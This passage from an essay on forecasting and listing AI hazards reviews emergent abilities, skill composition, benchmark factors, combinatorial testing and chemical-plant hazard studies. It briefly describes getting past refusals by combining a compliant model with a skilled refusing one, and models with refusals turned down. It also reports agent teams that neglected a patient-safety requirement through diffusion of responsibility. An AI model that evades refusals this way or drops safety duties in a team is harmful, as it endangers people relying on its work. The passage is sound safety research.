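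The prediction in Kott's example is about what swarms "would be able to" do, so a generous judge might accept it at level 3 and a strict one only at level 4. An even more generous standard, which requires only a promising direction and significant progress, raised the average score for the same forecasts from 76% to 89%. People checking a list of AI hazards also have to choose which level counts, because the entry "cyberattack" fits both a model that exploits a software flaw once in a laboratory and a model that criminals use every day.

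Forecasters can also list the right technology but misjudge when it will arrive. Kott mentions that Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, predicted in 1945 that intercontinental missiles would be impossible for many years. The Soviet Union successfully tested one in 1957. Bush had clearly considered the idea, and German engineers had already built long-range rockets, but he misjudged how long other engineers would need to make it work. The US Army later made the opposite mistake with its ambitious Future Combat System, which failed partly because the technology was not ready. Kott believes planners in the 1990s should have foreseen that the technology would take decades.

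#### Predicting performance without the invention

Forecasters who can't name future inventions can try to forecast what they will achieve. Kott measured weapons that fire directly at a target, from the longbow of 1300 to the tank of 2015, by the maximum energy they could direct at the target per unit of time and weight. The values fall roughly on one curve. This measure doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s, and about every 15 years after that.

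Someone in 1850 who knew that firepower was doubling every 15 years could have estimated the firepower of future weapons reasonably well, even though no one then could have described a modern tank. Kott argues that disruptive inventions sustain this kind of growth, because each new technology takes over as the previous one levels off. If he is right, people can sometimes predict how dangerous a class of technology will become without being able to list its members.

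The same data show how extrapolation can fail. A forecaster in 1835 who assumed that the old 60-year doubling time would continue would have predicted three doublings over the next 180 years, or an eightfold increase. At the new rate there were about 12 doublings, an increase of roughly 4,000 times, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of about 500. Kott links the change to the Industrial Revolution and other upheavals, but that explanation came long afterwards. He also derived his formula from the historical data, so its good fit to the past is weaker evidence than a successful prediction of new weapons would be.

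#### Warnings that people act on

Hetman notes that people may respond to a forecast in ways that make it come true or keep it from coming true, which further complicates judging hazard forecasts. A company that predicts a profitable engine may build it. If a government responds to a warning about a weapon by keeping people from getting one, an auditor who later looks for the weapon would score the warning as wrong.

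Álvarez and Ritchey describe an early use of morphological analysis to study a hazard. In 1967, the American nuclear weapons designer Theodore Taylor, who knew Zwicky's work, used it to survey nuclear threats from non-state groups. Taylor's paper attracted no attention when it came out, and his warnings reached a wider public only later, through a series of *New Yorker* interviews. No terrorist group has exploded a nuclear weapon since. That could be because Taylor overestimated the danger, because governments improved their security, or because the world has been lucky. Counting successful and failed predictions cannot show which explanation is right.

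The National Research Council instead proposes judging a forecast by whether people make better decisions with it than they would have made without it, even if it proves inaccurate. This is a fair standard for a warning, but it is harder to apply, since nobody can observe the decisions people would otherwise have made. It also makes a bad list too easy to excuse, because anyone who raises a false alarm can say that it made people more careful. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by stating beforehand what they expect to see if nobody acts, including the early steps that would show the danger was growing.

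### How often inventions use only known elements

Audits of forecasts depend on what the forecasters wrote down. A more direct approach is to break inventions into their elements and check whether those elements existed earlier. This is difficult for most technologies because people can disagree about what the elements are, for example in a telephone. Teng chose drugs because chemists have a standard way to divide a small molecule into functional groups, the clusters of atoms that largely determine its properties. An algorithm can identify the groups in each drug, so the researcher does not have to decide what counts as an element.

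Teng applied this to patented anti-allergic drugs, which have fairly simple structures and which companies have worked on since the 1930s. A drug counts as novel if it contains a group that no earlier drug in the data had. It counts as a recombination if all of its groups had appeared before but never together. The results for 1990 to 2010 were:

- 79% of new drugs were recombinations of known groups
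- 13% introduced a new group
- the remaining 8% were presumably new drugs with a familiar set of groups

The share of recombinations rose over time, while the share of novel drugs fell. Earlier researchers had to use less direct measures. Teng mentions, for example, that Youn and colleagues (2015) measured recombination through the technology classes of patents. Patent offices often create a class only after a technology begins to appear, so the first inventions of a new kind may look like combinations of older classes.

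These figures support the first position, that people can list the elements in advance, at least for this kind of invention. Someone who kept an up-to-date list of functional groups would have listed all the elements of about 87% of the new drugs before companies patented them. The figure might understate what people knew, since chemists in other fields could already have known a group that was new to anti-allergic drugs.

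One reason to be less optimistic is that the list has to be kept up to date. A drug from 2005 counts as a recombination even if one of its groups first appeared in 1995, but a list written in 1990 and never revised would have missed it. Suppose that 13 of 100 new drugs each introduced a new group, and that two later drugs among the 100 reused each of those groups. A list from 1990 would then lack an element of 13 + 26 = 39 drugs, and its coverage would be 61% instead of 87%. The more useful the new elements are, the faster an old list loses coverage. This matters for AI, where a list of tools and capabilities could be out of date within months.

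The other reason is that the missing drugs may be the important ones. Teng's evidence that new ingredients are worth more than new combinations comes from drugs that reached clinical trials: those with new groups produced a larger rise in the company's share price when it patented them, and later patents cited them more often. If a drug with a new group were worth three times as much as any other, the 13% would account for

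$$\frac{13 \times 3}{13 \times 3 + 87} \approx 31\%$$

of the total value. The factor of three is made up, but any factor above one means that coverage weighted by value is lower than the simple count suggests. Whether something similar holds for harm is unknown. New groups could be valuable for commercial reasons, such as stronger patents, that have nothing to do with danger.

Chemists also cannot predict new drugs just from knowing the elements. Companies screen up to millions of molecules when they look for a new medicine, and only a few survive this stage. The chemists already know most of the chemical groups involved, but they cannot tell from a list which combinations will affect the body in the way they want, so they have to test them.

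### Why a good ranking can miss what matters

Data on past combinations can help people decide which new ones to examine. Researchers can build a network that links two concepts when a paper or patent uses both. They can then train a model on older publications to rank the pairs not yet linked, and check the ranking against newer publications.

A common measure of success is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen pair that someone later connected ranks above a randomly chosen pair that nobody connected. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. Even a score as high as 0.95 is compatible with very different results.

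Suppose that there are a million unconnected pairs, that researchers later connect 1,000 of them, and that a team has time to examine the top 500. Here are two rankings that both score 0.95:

| Where the 1,000 later-connected pairs are | AUC | Found in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 950 at the very top, 50 at the very bottom | 0.95 | 500 |
| All just below 49,950 pairs that nobody connects | 0.95 | 0 |

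The second ranking places each of the 1,000 pairs above 95% of the 999,000 pairs that nobody connects, which is enough for a high score. But the other 5%, almost 50,000 pairs, all come first, so the team finds nothing. When the targets of a search are rare, even a small error rate produces many false leads.

The first ranking looks much better, but it could be worse for someone who is looking for hazards. Everything depends on which 50 pairs are at the bottom. Suppose that each pair $i$ would do damage $s_i$ if someone connected it, and that $a_i$ is the share of never-connected pairs that rank below it. A version of the AUC that gives more weight to severe cases is

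$$\text{weighted AUC} = \frac{\sum_i s_i\,a_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

If the 950 pairs at the top would each do one unit of damage and the 50 at the bottom would each do 1,000 units, the weighted score is

$$\frac{950 \times 1 + 50{,}000 \times 0}{950 + 50{,}000} \approx 0.02$$

The ordinary score is still 0.95, because it counts a trivial connection and a catastrophic one equally.

This example is extreme, but a model that learns from past publications can be expected to err in that direction, because it will usually give high scores to pairs that resemble earlier ones. Two popular concepts in the same field are likely to appear together in a paper soon, even if the result is dull. An obscure technique from one field and an unsolved problem in another have little shared history, so the model is unlikely to rank them highly. Zwicky's water-breathing ramjet might have ranked poorly, since few people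 worked on both jet engines and torpedoes.

A team could reserve part of its budget for low-ranked pairs that specialists think would be very harmful if they worked. It would need a separate estimate of severity, which publication data alone do not provide. Starting at the bottom of the ranking would not help, since most unlikely combinations are unlikely because they are useless, and the team would find hundreds of thousands of them there.

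Such rankings also omit some combinations entirely. A ranking of pairs leaves out any effect that needs three elements together, like the current that Faraday produced with a magnet, a coil and motion. It also leaves out any concept missing from the older publications, so a system trained on the drugs of 1990 could not have ranked a combination containing a functional group that appeared later. These omissions do not lower the AUC, which covers only the pairs in the ranking. Better prediction can therefore help people choose what to test from a list that is too long, but it does not help them notice that an element is missing from the list.

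## Whether a combined ability can be predicted from its parts

If a developer could calculate a combined ability from its parts, it would not need to rank combinations. It could measure 20 capabilities one at a time and calculate the million or so combinations without testing them, in the simplest case by multiplication. A short list of capabilities would then be enough, as long as it contained the right ones.

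### When every step has to succeed

Suppose a model must get all four steps of a task right, and success at one step has no effect on the others. If the model succeeds at each step with probability $p$, it completes the task with probability $p^4$. With ten steps, the probability is $p^{10}$.

| Success at each step | Four-step task | Ten-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 24% | 3% |
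| 80% | 41% | 11% |
| 90% | 66% | 35% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% |

Evaluators who recorded only whether the model finished the ten-step task would see almost no progress until it was about 80% reliable at each step, and then a rapid rise. They could have predicted the rise by also measuring the model's reliability at each step.

This prediction relies on the steps being independent. If a model succeeds at each of four steps half the time, its success rate on the whole task could be anywhere from 0%, if two of the steps never succeed in the same attempt, to 50%, if the same attempts succeed at every step. At 90% per step, the range is 60% to 90%. Separate scores are therefore least informative about the whole task when a model is still mediocre at the parts, which is when a warning would be most useful.

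Abilities other than the steps themselves can also change the result. Suppose the model notices when a step has failed and retries it once. Its success rate per step rises from 50% to 75%, and its success rate on the four-step task rises from 6% to 32%. An analyst who listed only the four steps would leave out the ability to notice mistakes.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued for several years about whether sudden jumps in ability were real. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples. The smaller versions of GPT-3, for instance, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, but the score jumped at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable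 numbers in a model).

Experts can misread why a model fails a test. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meaning when it was given one example. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design but was about three times as large, later beat chance. People had already listed this ability and written a test for it, but they still could not tell that a larger model would have it.

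Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. Their explanation is the multiplication above. Suppose that a model with $N$ parameters must get $L$ tokens right, where a token is a small piece of text such as a digit. If the error on each token falls smoothly as models grow, the chance of a fully correct answer is approximately

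$$\text{Accuracy}(N) \approx \left(e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}\right)^{L}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ a negative one. For large $L$, this stays near zero and then climbs steeply, even though nothing sudden happens to the individual tokens.

They had several kinds of evidence:

- On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give no partial credit.
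- When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size.
- When they asked many more questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic turned out to beat chance. (A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.)
- They could produce apparent jumps in image models by choosing a harsh scoring rule.

Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts."

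This explained many of the jumps well, but not all of them. Wei and colleagues had already considered the objection and pointed out that some jumps occurred on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to credit, and that smoother measures had not enabled them to predict when a jump would come. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, so the difference in ability between larger and smaller models is real in this case.

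All-or-nothing scoring is often right for dangerous capabilities, because attack code that is 90% correct may not break into anything. Partial credit can still provide a warning, but only if someone has named the task and identified its parts. The dispute was therefore mainly about when a listed ability would appear, not about how to find unlisted ones.

Later work suggests that sudden jumps are only one of several problems for forecasters. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18. On the others, it got worse, rose and then fell, showed no trend, or was too noisy to extrapolate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from several such studies that carefully chosen scoring rules can reduce this irregularity but not eliminate it.

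### Whether models learn the parts first

If a model always learned the parts of a combined ability before the whole, testers could watch the parts and get some warning. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues examined this in a simple, controlled setting in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023). They trained image generators on pictures of circles and triangles that were either red or blue and either large or small. The generators saw only four of the eight possible combinations in training.

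The generators first learned to draw the kinds they had seen, and then kinds that differed from these in one property. Last, they learned to draw the small blue triangle, which differed in two. This ability appeared quite suddenly, around the 40th pass through the training data. Shape and size had been roughly right since early in training, and the delay came from learning to change colour.

Okawa and colleagues explain the jump with a simple model. Suppose that a combined ability needs $n$ basic ones, and that in each period of training the system has a chance $p$ of learning each basic ability it still lacks. After $t$ periods, the probability that it has all of them is

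$$P(n) = \left(1 - (1-p)^t\right)^n$$

If $p$ is 10%, the system needs 7 periods for an even chance of having one particular basic ability, 12 for having two and 26 for having ten. A combination of ten therefore takes less than four times as long as a single ability. Once a system has learned most of the basic abilities, a very large number of combinations can become possible within a short time.

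This model assumes that a system with all the parts can put them together, but the same experiments showed that this is not always true. In one version, every large shape in the training pictures was red and every small one was blue. The training pictures included both shapes, colours and sizes, but the generator drew small triangles in response to some requests for small circles. Further training on the missing kinds of picture did not fix this. Okawa and colleagues mention a similar failure in Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. It could draw lizards in unfamiliar colours but struggled to do so with pandas, often changing the background or lighting instead. They warn against applying results from such simple pictures directly to large models.

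Language models provide similar evidence. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 that chain simple ones together. One combined task is to turn "write" into "WRITING", which requires adding "-ing" and capitalising the word. They tested versions of models saved during training, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters, to see when each task became possible. Different models learned the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical orders).

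The models usually learned the combined task no earlier than its parts (54 of 76 cases). In 19 cases they learned it before one of its parts, and in three cases before both. Some of these exceptions may be measurement noise, or the models may have found a way to do the combined task without chaining the parts. Either way, a tester who waited for both parts before testing the combined task would have been late in 29% of cases.

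Liu and colleagues also tried to predict how quickly a model would learn a combined task they had left out, based on how similar the model's internal activity was on different tasks. When they could use other combined tasks as a guide, the average error was between 7 and 20 percentage points, depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks, the error rose by 13.5 points on average. This suggests that combined tasks share something that simple tasks lack, so a developer who wants to predict combinations should test at least some of them.

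### Combining skills in writing

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) offers an explanation of why models can combine skills. It treats each piece of text as using a random combination of basic skills. Under the paper's assumptions, a model that gets better at predicting text also gets better at using several skills together, including combinations it never saw in training. Making the model ten times larger would roughly double the number of skills it can combine, so if a model could combine two, one a hundred times larger could combine about eight.

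*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test that grew partly out of this theory. The researchers listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and the red herring, and 100 topics, such as sewing and duelling. They picked $k$ skills and a topic at random and asked a model to write a short, sensible passage on that topic using all $k$ skills. This is hard for people too. The researchers needed more than seven minutes on average to write each passage with four skills.

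The table compares the results for GPT-4, the best model in the test, with predictions made by multiplication. The predictions are calculated from GPT-4's score on pairs of skills, on the assumption that every skill is an independent step.

| Skills to combine | Passages with full marks | Prediction from pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 68% | 91% |
| 4 | 52% | 88% |
| 5 | 36% | 86% |
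| 6 | 29% | 83% |

The prediction is far too high for GPT-4. Fitting several skills into a few sentences is apparently harder than using each of them, and we can't tell how much harder from scores on pairs. The comparison is rough, because full marks also required the passage to make sense, stay on topic and keep to a length limit, and the scores count the best of three attempts. This error would have been safe, since a tester would have expected more ability than the model had. But a prediction could be dangerously low when one skill makes another easier to use, as with noticing mistakes.

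Ordinary benchmark scores were not a reliable guide either. Falcon-180B ranked above LLaMA-2-70B on a popular leaderboard but did worse on Skill-Mix. The researchers suspected that developers had trained some models to do well on the leaderboard.

They also estimated that when GPT-4 answered five-skill prompts correctly, at least a third of its answers combined skills and topics that had never occurred together in its training text. The estimate assumes that skills occur independently in that text, which the researchers could check only for pairs of skills. If the estimate is right, testers cannot rule out a combination of skills just because no training document contains it.

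Grading was a weakness. LLaMA-2 gave higher marks than GPT-4 did, especially to other LLaMA-2 models. When five researchers tried grading, their marks differed from one another's by more than their average differed from GPT-4's. Testers would have a similar problem with combinations that involve persuasion or deception, though they can judge more objectively whether a model has broken into a computer.

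### A few factors behind most scores

The experiments on combinations suggest that the parts predict the whole imperfectly. Studies of benchmark scores are more encouraging, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Researchers can use factor analysis to find how few underlying factors would account for this pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used 156 models and ten benchmarks, and found that a single factor explains 75% of the variation in scores. The figure is 79% in *One Capability or Many?* (2026) and 90% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which used 19 models and five benchmarks.

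How much one general ability explains depends on which tests researchers include. If it explained nearly everything, a list of dangerous capabilities could be very short. However, in *CogBattery* (2026), which compares 54 models on cognitive tasks that people also take, the largest component explains only 39% of the variation, and the analysis needs two dimensions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge, although some of its correlations come from as few as five models. A developer that assumed a model was bad at hacking because it knew little biology could be badly wrong.

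A strong general factor can still be useful for forecasting. Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared about 100 public models and found that a few underlying dimensions predicted much of their performance. They could use simpler benchmarks to predict how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps. Several supposedly emergent abilities also followed smooth S-shaped curves that could be predicted from smaller models. This is some of the best evidence that a complex ability can follow from simpler ones.

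In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions and developed a method that chooses the most informative questions to ask. After a model had answered only 16 questions, they could predict its scores on 112 held-out tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points.

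An error of this size matters little when choosing a chatbot but could matter a lot when assessing a danger. If the predicted success rate for a harmful task is 0% but the true rate is 7%, a user who tries 20 times has a 77% chance of at least one success.

#### Rating what a task demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to explain scores as well as predict them. They use 18 scales, which cover abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, areas of knowledge, and other sources of difficulty such as how unusual the task is. The method has roughly these steps:

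1. A language model rates how much of each ability a question demands, from 0 to 5 or more. The researchers used GPT-4o, whose ratings agreed well with those of five people.
2. They give the model under study thousands of rated questions. Its ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time.
3. They compare the model's abilities with the demands of a new question. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low.
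4. For more accurate predictions, they train a statistical model on the ratings and past results.

They applied this to 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The AUC for ranking questions that a model gets right above those it gets wrong was 0.84 for familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. Most of the drop from 0.81 to 0.75 came from the models that reason step by step, which included the three strongest in the study. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because too few questions were hard enough to challenge the strongest models.

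A language model can rate a described task in seconds, so a developer with a long list of hazards could use the ratings to choose which ones to test properly. The developer would still need better evidence on long tasks in which a model acts in the world, since Zhou and colleagues had few benchmarks of that kind. Like the rankings of untried pairs of concepts, these forecasts can help narrow a list of hazards but can't identify hazards missing from it.

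### How software testers cover combinations

Software engineers have a different way to deal with too many combinations. A program may have dozens of settings, and some faults appear only when several of them have particular values. Kuhn and colleagues at NIST, the American standards agency, found that a few factors together are enough to trigger most faults. Testers who try every combination of values for each pair or triple of settings can therefore expect to find most faults without testing every possible arrangement.

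They can do this with surprisingly few tests, because each test covers many pairs at once. For 20 factors that are each either on or off, eight tests cover every pair of settings. One way to construct them is as follows:

1. Leave all the factors off in the first test.
2. Switch each factor on in exactly four of the other seven tests, using a different group of four for each factor. There are $\binom{7}{4} = 35$ such groups, which is more than enough for 20 factors.

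Any two groups of four tests out of seven must overlap, so every pair of factors is on together in at least one test. Because the groups are different, each factor in the pair is also on without the other in at least one test. Both are off in the first test.

| Largest number of factors a fault needs | One test for each set | Tests that cover many sets at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 210 | 8 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 70 or fewer |
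| 4 | 6,195 | 175 or fewer |

The last two figures on the right come from choosing the settings at random. Three on-off factors have eight possible settings, so 20 factors have 1,140 × 8 = 9,120 settings of three. A random test misses any particular one with probability 7/8. The expected number that 70 tests all miss is

$$9{,}120 \times \left(\frac{7}{8}\right)^{70} \approx 0.8$$

Since this is less than one, at least one set of 70 tests covers them all. Even covering every set of four would take well under 500 tests.

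If this worked for AI capabilities, it would be a strong answer to the third position, that a full list would be too long to test. But nobody can switch a model's abilities on and off the way a programmer can switch a program's encryption on and off. A tester cannot, for example, run the same model without its knowledge of chemistry.

Testers can instead choose tasks that require different abilities, but requiring many abilities at once can hide a dangerous pair. If two software features clash, the fault will usually appear even when eight others are on, so one test can check all 45 pairs among ten features. By contrast, suppose that a model is dangerous because it combines persuasion with planning. If a task requires these two abilities and eight others, the model will fail when it lacks any of the eight, and testers won't see the danger. Even if the model were 90% reliable at each of the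 ten, it would fail the task 65% of the time. Testers would learn little about any particular pair from a failure, whereas a success would show that all ten abilities worked together.

The software method works better for the parts of an AI system that people can switch on or off, such as web access, the ability to run code, long-term memory, output filters and the training that makes a model refuse requests. In the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, the models had their refusals turned down. With 20 such settings, eight arrangements would cover every on/off combination of any two. Testers would have to repeat each arrangement because models do not behave the same way every time. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs, they would need 59 runs of each arrangement, or 472 in total.

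Covering every pair of settings might still not be enough. Two settings that are dangerous together might both be on in only one of the eight arrangements, and an output filter might also be on in that one and block the harm. Testers would have to cover every triple to be sure of seeing the two settings together without the filter. They would also have to know which settings to list.

### Several models working together

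In the 2024 paper *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, the computer scientists Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed that people can combine two individually safe models to carry out harmful tasks that neither does reliably alone. One model might have the necessary skill but refuse harmful requests, while the other complies but is less skilled. A developer that tests only its own model can correctly find that it is safe alone and still miss what a user could do by combining it with others. Releasing a second model can also make the first more dangerous, even if the first hasn't changed.

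Copies of the same model can also behave differently as a team than one does alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost limit that made this impossible, so the agents had to decide which mattered more. In some runs, a single agent did all the work. In others, a project manager agent divided it among eight others.

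The teams' programs usually missed more cases of sepsis than the single agents' programs did. For Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower with a team than with a single agent, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was only about one point lower. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore could not have predicted the size of the gap from tests of the single agent or from the team's results on the other task.

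These results concern propensity more than capability, since the teams were able to build safer programs. On the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to fix it if they did. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The explanation was weaker for the news recommender.

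Knowing the cause helped the researchers find a remedy. The teams generally behaved much more like single agents when the manager wrote down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them. Having agents chat as a group or review each other's work did not reliably help. The effect of dividing up the work was hard to predict but fairly easy to observe by testing a whole team. Developers can test the teams they plan to deploy, but not every team that users might assemble from different companies' models.

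## What lists of hazards have caught and missed

Chemical engineers have listed hazards systematically since the 1960s, so their lists can be judged against decades of experience. Their main method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* defines as a "structured and systematic examination" of a planned or existing process. A team works through the plant one section at a time, pairing each process variable, such as flow, temperature or pressure, with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For each resulting deviation, the team asks what could cause it and what would happen next. For example, a blocked filter might cause "less flow" in a cooling pipe, which could overheat the reactor.

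This is close to filling in a morphological box, with variables and guide words as the parameters. The accident record therefore gives some idea of how well a systematic list works when specialists write it with a detailed plan of the system. AI risk lists are much newer, but several hazards have appeared since the first ones were written.

### Hazard studies checked against accidents

The most direct evidence comes from *Can Process Plant QRA Reduce Risk?* (Taylor, 2016), which compared risk analyses of 92 process plants with what happened at those plants over 36 years. The plants had 26 major accidents. The paper says in one passage that the analyses failed to predict five of them and in another that they failed to predict six, so the analyses predicted between 77% and 81% of the accidents.

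Most plants probably do worse, because Taylor appears to have been checking predictions from his own group, whose analyses were unusually thorough. They drew on HAZOP results and plant inspections, whereas a standard commercial analysis considers only leaks from holes in pipes and vessels. When Taylor later used software to suggest safety measures for the same plants, the thorough method produced an average of 18 suggestions per process unit, compared with four from the standard method.

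Suokas and Pyy (1988) had earlier arrived at a lower figure in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*. They collected 69 descriptions of accidents and disturbances, most from seven Finnish plants, and judged which of the contributing factors HAZOP and three other methods would have identified. The share of factors identified was 55% overall, 66% for physical factors, 49% for human factors and 33% for factors involving management and information. Nobody had carried out these analyses beforehand, so the figures depend on the researchers' judgement of what a team would have noticed.

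Part of the gap between 55% and about 80% may come from what the researchers counted. Taylor counted accidents, while Suokas and Pyy counted contributing factors, and an accident usually has several. Suppose that an accident has three contributors and that analysts have an independent 55% chance of finding each one. The probabilities are

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - 0.45^3 \approx 91\%, \qquad P(\text{all three}) = 0.55^3 \approx 17\%$$

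Analysts can therefore be fairly good at finding something to fix even if they rarely foresee the whole sequence of events. If every contributor is necessary, removing any one of them prevents the accident. The same would be true of a dangerous combination of AI capabilities, as long as nothing else could substitute for the missing one.

How complete a list looks also depends on what researchers compare it with. In *Measuring Hazard Identification*, Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006) cite earlier experiments by Suokas on HAZOP. HAZOP found 89% of the hazards within its intended scope that any analysis in the experiment had identified, but 71% of the hazards in accident reports. Analysts tend to think of the same hazards, so comparing their lists with each other can make them all look more complete than they are.

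| Study | What the researchers checked | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 26 major accidents at 92 plants | 77–81% |
| Suokas, as reported by Caseley and colleagues | HAZOP against hazards in accident reports | 71% |
| Suokas and Pyy | Contributors to 69 accidents and disturbances | 55% |

*Causes of Process Safety Incidents* (2016), by the safety consultancy Primatech, reviewed 68 incidents that the US Chemical Safety Board had investigated and found deficiencies in every hazard analysis the plants had carried out. Because the review covered only incidents, it contains no plants where a good analysis prevented an accident. It is useful evidence about how analyses fail but cannot show how often they do.

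### Why a systematic search still misses hazards

A small experiment by a Danish chemical company and the Risø National Laboratory shows how a method that is complete in principle can still miss hazards in practice. In *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (1982), Taylor, Hansen and colleagues applied several methods in turn to one methanol plant. They defined completeness both as the share of potential risk sources found and as the share of the expected loss found, which is much like coverage weighted by severity.

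The HAZOP should in principle have covered every disturbance in the plant. The team then went through the operating procedure step by step, asking what would happen if an operator did something too early, too late or not at all, and made 23 further changes to the plant. The HAZOP had missed many of the problems behind these changes because nobody had written the operating procedures yet. Three people then spent 20 minutes on a third check, using a checklist drawn from about 2,000 past accidents, and found one more hazard.

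Engineers still found a serious fault around the time the plant started up. A single failure in the control system could have opened a valve and released boiling methanol. The team had noticed the problem earlier, but its written note was ambiguous. A reviewer could reasonably count this hazard as listed, even though the note had not led anyone to fix the fault.

Checklists of causes seemed to help. The team recorded 19 possible disturbances with a checklist, while an earlier analysis of similar equipment recorded nine without one. This fits the explanation in Suokas's 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, that some omissions result from the way the methods search. The methods work more like rules of thumb than the algorithms they resemble. A team prompted to consider "less flow" still has to think of a blocked filter as a possible cause.

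Accidents with several causes are particularly hard to identify in advance. Baybutt (2003), in *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents*, points out that engineers design plants so that a catastrophe requires several failures. This makes catastrophes rare, but each additional failure also makes the sequence harder to imagine and easier to dismiss as not credible. HAZOP makes these accidents even harder to identify because it divides the plant into sections, and the causes may lie in different sections. AI developers take a similar risk when they assign cyber, biology and persuasion to separate teams.

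Baybutt also lists more mundane reasons, such as teams getting tired, dismissing dangers they have lived with for years, and copying results from one part of the plant to another that looks the same. Longer checklists only partly help. One standard guide has 46 pages of questions, and Baybutt thinks repeating them for every part of a plant would exhaust the team and cancel out the benefit.

Automation might deal with the tiredness, but early systems had poor precision. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, mention one program for which reviewers judged only about 10–30% of the suggested scenarios correct and useful. Others claimed much better results, but nobody had organised a proper comparison. These programs are also much older than current language models.

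Taylor judged that four of the missed scenarios were unpredictable with the knowledge available to the analysts. Two of these, a runaway reaction and a spontaneous fire, could not be reproduced in a laboratory even afterwards. Another was a hydrogen explosion in a diesel tank, a type of accident the analysts did not know about, although a report of one had already been published. This case is less like the ozone layer, because a better literature search could have found the hazard.

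These success rates are probably optimistic for AI, because process engineers have drawings that show every pipe and valve and know what each is for, while AI developers have nothing comparable for a model's abilities. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that even in industry, HAZOP and similar tools rely on assumptions about what causes accidents, and that these assumptions are no longer complete, partly because of the growing use of computers.

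### Hazards that people listed and did not fix

Most of the accidents in Taylor's study happened even though analysts had predicted them and recommended ways to reduce the risk. On one gas platform, the analysts recommended a formal permit system for maintenance work. Management rejected it because the platform had no room for a permit office. Six years later, contractors started work on a compressor without isolating it properly, and the resulting explosion killed 11 people. At another plant, workers removed a dangerous water hose on the day the analysts advised them to. Six months later the hose was back in use, and a steam explosion killed the foreman.

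Managers were most likely to ignore a recommendation if they did not believe the accident could happen. From 1994, Taylor's group added photographs and histories of similar accidents, specific designs, and an estimate of costs and benefits to its reports. After that, plants eventually carried out every recommendation, although some took several years. Major accidents fell to about half the average rate for the whole study.

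The most valuable entries on a list of AI hazards would be those for things that have never happened, but managers may find these easiest to postpone because there are no photographs of them.

### How far lists agree

If two competent teams independently wrote nearly the same list of hazards, that would be some evidence that neither had missed much. Caseley and colleagues had an unusual chance to compare two teams' lists when two contractors competed for the same British defence contract. Both contractors worked from the same requirements and safety standard, and they spent almost the same time on the related safety tasks (344 and 350 hours).

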